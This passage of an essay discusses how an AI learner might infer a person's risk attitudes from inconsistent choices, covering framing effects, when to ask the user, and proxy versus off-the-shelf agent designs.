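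A learner can reduce the ambiguity in inconsistent choices by discarding those made under conditions that impair a person's attention or understanding. Suppose Kate gives one answer after reading the odds while distracted and another after seeing them in a picture. The learner can drop the first answer and keep the second. Even so, someone has to decide what counts as an impairment and which details are irrelevant. For example, a person who chooses a cake at the front of the counter but not the same cake at the back has not contradicted herself if she sees them as different options.

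Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck suggested in 2020 that we could learn from people whose choices do not depend on how the options are framed. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. Suppose the wording pushes people in only one direction, so that anyone who would choose the certain programme when reading about deaths would also choose it when reading about lives saved. Then 22% of people would choose the certain programme under either wording, 28% would choose the gamble under either wording, and the remaining 50% would switch with the wording. Among those who choose consistently, 22 out of 50, or 44%, prefer the certain programme.

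Using that figure for everyone requires the further assumption that people swayed by the wording have the same preferences as people who are not. That may be false, for example if the consistent people are better with numbers and more comfortable with risk. Without the assumption, we can say only that between 22% and 72% of the whole group prefer the certain programme. Either way, the method describes a population, so if Kate is one of the people the wording sways, the preferences of those it didn't sway are weak evidence about hers.

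Bernheim and colleagues examined how to decide which choices to discard in their 2026 study of improvable decisions. They would rather keep some bad choices than discard good ones, because discarding a person's considered choice can lead a planner to overrule it. But the tests they compared give conflicting results about which choices to discard. Under the comparison with riskless tasks, both the common-ratio effect and the refusal of small favourable bets count as errors, while dropping the choices that people felt unsure about makes both patterns stronger. Kate's legitimate attitude can therefore appear more or less cautious depending on the test.

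The test that Bernheim and colleagues trust most checks whether people understood their options. It gives no reason to discard either pattern, although it misses many poor choices. A person can misunderstand the options, fail to find the best one, or pursue the wrong objective, and even a better questionnaire could not establish that last error. Evidence can show that someone misunderstood, but they doubt it could ever prove that a person who understood everything and chose well by her own standards should have wanted something else. If Kate knows that ten tickets in a hundred will win and still likes the lottery at $18, only a normative argument could count against her choice.

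### Asking when plausible attitudes disagree

The learner can keep several accounts of Kate's choices, act when they all lead to the same choice, and ask her when they don't. Suppose it considers three plausible values for her 10% chance of $100: $18.60 if her probability weighting reflects her preferences, $10 if she misjudges the odds, and $5.60 if she wants to follow expected utility and stands by her price for the coin flip. It can choose the lottery over a sure $5, and a sure $20 over the lottery, without asking her. If the sure amount is between $5.60 and $18.60, the accounts lead to different choices, so it would ask her.

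Whether the disagreement justifies a question depends on the stakes. Suppose the alternative is a sure $15, and the learner thinks it equally likely that her weighting is a taste or a misjudgement. Taking the $15 costs her $3.60 if it is a taste and nothing if it is a misjudgement, an average of $1.80. Taking the lottery would cost her more on average. A question that settled the matter would be worth up to $1.80 to her, which may be less than the annoyance of answering it. With sums a thousand times larger, it would be worth up to $1,800. One answer could also settle many later decisions, so a question may be worth asking even when the current choice alone would not justify it.

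*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives this approach a formal justification. The paper models an assistant that learns a person's utilities from her preferences and can then act, do nothing or defer to her. If the person is perfectly rational, the assistant always has reason to defer. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities. An assistant that keeps a single best guess of her utilities treats her disagreement as one more mistake and has no reason to consult her.

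Benavoli and colleagues also argue that the assistant should let people decline to rank two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to expected utility lists both risk aversion and goods that people cannot compare on one scale as major challenges to the theory. Suppose Kate cannot say whether a safe job near her family is better than a risky one abroad. If the learner forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other next month, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes her look irrational to the assistant. A logit learner would conclude that the jobs have almost equal value. It could test this by adding a small bonus to one job. If the jobs were equally good, the bonus should make her prefer that job, but if she can't compare them, she may remain undecided.

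This approach depends on which accounts of Kate's behaviour the learner considers. If it included every account that fits, even the one on which she hates money, the accounts would never agree and the learner would have to ask about everything. If it considers too few, the accounts may agree on something she would reject. Deciding which attitudes are plausible is still a normative judgement, though a weaker one than choosing a single attitude.

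The inner-agent objection applies here too. Kate may form a preference while she answers rather than report one she already had, and a different question might have led her to a different preference. There is still good reason to ask her, because if her attitude is unsettled, she has a better claim to settle it than the program's developer does.

Sometimes a person can't answer questions about their attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report Buchak's view that someone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. This is a natural rule for a doctor treating an unconscious patient, but it could be expensive as a general rule for software, because a program that always assumed extreme caution would keep most people's pensions out of the stock market.

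### What should an AI agent do?

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these questions to AI agents that act for people with little supervision. They begin with three positions that the philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes: an agent must copy its client's attitude to risk, must follow some external standard, or may use any reasonable attitude.

Whether the learner should copy a client's attitude to risk or impose a normative model depends partly on why risk matters to her. Suppose a cautious client discovers that her adviser bet her savings on a long shot and won. If she cares about risk only because of how things turn out, she has lost nothing. If she minds having her savings put at risk, he has harmed her even though she is richer. Copying her attitude matters more in the second case. It also matters more when the agent represents her to other people, for example by writing her emails, because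 they will take its decisions as hers.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which copies its user's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose developer offers a few fixed attitudes and tells users how each has performed. Even a proxy may need guardrails that exclude reckless attitudes, just as a self-driving car should not copy an owner who drives far above the speed limit. To illustrate the tool, they use an example from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%. None of the portfolios is made up only of stocks or only of bonds, so the experts have already ruled out some attitudes before the client chooses.

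Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable strengths in the tool model, because developers share responsibility for what their agents do and individual attitudes are so hard to measure. They do not recommend building any one theory of risk into an agent, since different theories fit different people, and even the same person at different times. Instead, they suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five classes. In their illustration, an agent would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight, average users three hours, and the most daring one hour. The agent could then adjust its travel decisions to the user's behaviour and feedback, but would not apply what it learned about travel to health or investments.

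This is a sensible starting point for a new user, and the weak correlations between different areas of life support keeping the adjustments separate. However, the agent cannot derive a three-hour allowance from a rating of 5. The developer chooses that number, and in doing so judges how much a missed flight matters compared with time in an airport. The classes may also be cruder than necessary for narrow tasks with stated odds, where a user's earlier choices are a good guide.

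### Why imitation is not neutral

Some of these disputes remain when a system learns by copying people. The developer does not have to define rationality or bias, but someone has to select the examples. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that developers can either train on only the best behaviour, which leaves them with little data, or include behaviour of lower quality. To recognise the best behaviour, they need a standard that the behaviour does not provide.

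The developer also has to decide how an imitator should handle inconsistency. Suppose Kate takes the lottery over a sure $15 on 80% of occasions. Two imitators could learn this from the same data, and one could then take the lottery 80% of the time while the other takes it every time. Taking it every time treats her other choices as slips, which is what the logit rule assumes. Taking it 80% of the time reproduces any slips, and makes sense mainly if she values variety for its own sake.

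Framing raises the same difficulty, because a program usually receives its options as a table of payoffs and probabilities, without the wording that influences people. Its developer has to choose a reference point before the program can copy the student who wants either $62 or $29, depending on the framing.
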